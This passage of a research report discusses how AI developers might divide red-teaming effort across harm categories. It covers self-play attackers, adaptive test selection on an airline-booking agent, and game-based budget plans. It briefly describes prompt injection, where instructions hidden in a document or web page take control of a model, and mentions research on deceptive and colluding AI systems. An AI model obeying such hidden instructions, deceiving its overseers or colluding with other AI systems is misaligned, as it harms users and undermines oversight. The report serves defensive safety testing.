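Training the same model against a fixed set of attacks left the second figure at 50.5%, so training against an opponent that adapts seems to help. The gain was smallest against the attacker that planned ahead, which is probably the tested attacker most like a determined misuser.

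SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026) describes a similarly built attacker, an internal system that OpenAI trained through self-play to search its models for prompt injection weaknesses. These weaknesses let instructions hidden in a document or web page take control of a model that reads it.

Self-play improves a model's defences but doesn't determine how to divide red-teaming effort between harm categories. Liu and colleagues fixed the mix of starting prompts in advance, with half harmful and half harmless. A developer using the method would still have to decide how many of the harmful prompts should be about biology and how many about fraud.

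In their experiments, an attacker rewarded mainly for success came to use a single tactic in 86% of its attacks when it was trained against a defender that never changed. When both sides learned, no tactic made up more than 30% of attacks. If a developer directs its testing budget toward attacks that have succeeded, its testing could become just as narrow.

### Why finding more failures is a different goal

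Adaptive allocation starts with little information and moves tests towards where failures appear. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, tested it on an AI agent that handles airline bookings. They replayed 824 recorded trials of 70 scenarios under different rules for choosing the next test. Each scenario had an impact score, from 1 for looking up information to 5 for an action that can't be undone.

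Their best rule for small budgets uses Thompson sampling. For each scenario, the program keeps a range of plausible failure rates, draws one at random, and multiplies it by the impact score. It runs the scenario with the highest result and updates that scenario's range. Scenarios with few trials have wide ranges, so the program still chooses them sometimes. It also guesses the failure rates of untried scenarios from features such as whether they involve a payment.

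The table shows average results after 50 tests. Each number of failures is the paper's figure for cost multiplied by its figure for failures found per dollar.

| Rule for choosing the next test | Failures found | Total impact of those failures |
|---|---|---|
| Every scenario equally often | 22 | 62 |
| Highest observed failure rate | 42 | 166 |
| Highest failure rate × impact | 42 | 205 |
| Thompson sampling with scenario features | 44 | 215 |

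Both adaptive rules in the middle rows found 42 failures, but the one that factored in impact found more serious ones. The best possible total was 250. The advantage of adapting shrank as the budget grew, and by 700 tests all the adaptive rules had found nearly everything.

This is good evidence that equal division wastes tests when some scenarios never fail. But it comes from one airline benchmark, and its impact scores differ by at most a factor of five. A pandemic does vastly more than five times the harm of a single scam.

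A total weighted by impact also doesn't measure how much harm the testing prevents. It counts every failed trial, so ten failures in the same scenario count ten times, although engineers might need only one to find and fix the cause. It gives a weakness that testers find within minutes the same weight as an equally harmful one that takes them weeks to find, even though the second is more likely to remain when the model is released.

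In the worked example, the two goals lead to very different divisions of effort. A developer that knew the discovery rates and wanted only to find as many of the three weaknesses as possible would spend 189 hours on biology, 129 on cyber and 82 on fraud.

| Goal of the plan | Weaknesses found, on average | Harm if nobody switches | Harm if everyone switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the most weaknesses | 2.74 | 1.03 | 15.1 |
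| Frequency-based | 2.60 | 0.64 | 36.3 |
| Worst-case | 2.24 | 5.6 | 5.6 |

The first plan finds the most weaknesses. The frequency-based plan leaves less harm if the share of attackers in each category stays fixed, and the worst-case plan leaves less if all attackers switch categories. A manager who judged red teams by the number of jailbreaks they reported would prefer the first plan in either case.

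In *RedTWIZ*, Horal, Pina and colleagues (2025) compared dividing attack attempts equally among categories of malicious request with adapting the division to earlier results. They reported that attacks on one model succeeded 84% of the time with the equal division and 85% to 87.5% of the time with adaptive division.

Maji and Ghose Chowdhury warn that a scenario with few tests should be considered unexamined rather than safe. This is another reason to guarantee a minimum amount of testing for categories such as biology, where weaknesses are hard to find.

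### Has anyone tried a game-based budget?

Searches of a large preprint archive and the web in December 2026 found no trial of setting a red-teaming budget with a security game, and no AI developer or government institute that does this. The searches did not cover news archives, and a company could be using such a method without publishing it.

Government institutes work on both red teaming and game theory. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) worked with UK AISI, Gray Swan and several AI companies to analyse a large public competition in attacking AI agents (*Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*). UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* sets out problems that the institute wants researchers to study. These include how to get honest information from a deceptive AI system and how to stop AI systems from colluding, but not how to divide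 a testing budget.

A developer could run an inexpensive first trial by recording a large set of attacks in every harm category, then replaying them under a game-based plan, an adaptive plan and its current plan, much as Maji and Ghose Chowdhury did with airline bookings. It could then compare how much serious harm each plan would have uncovered in the same number of hours. The recordings would not show how misusers react to better safeguards, so the developer would still have to assume what share would switch to another harm category.
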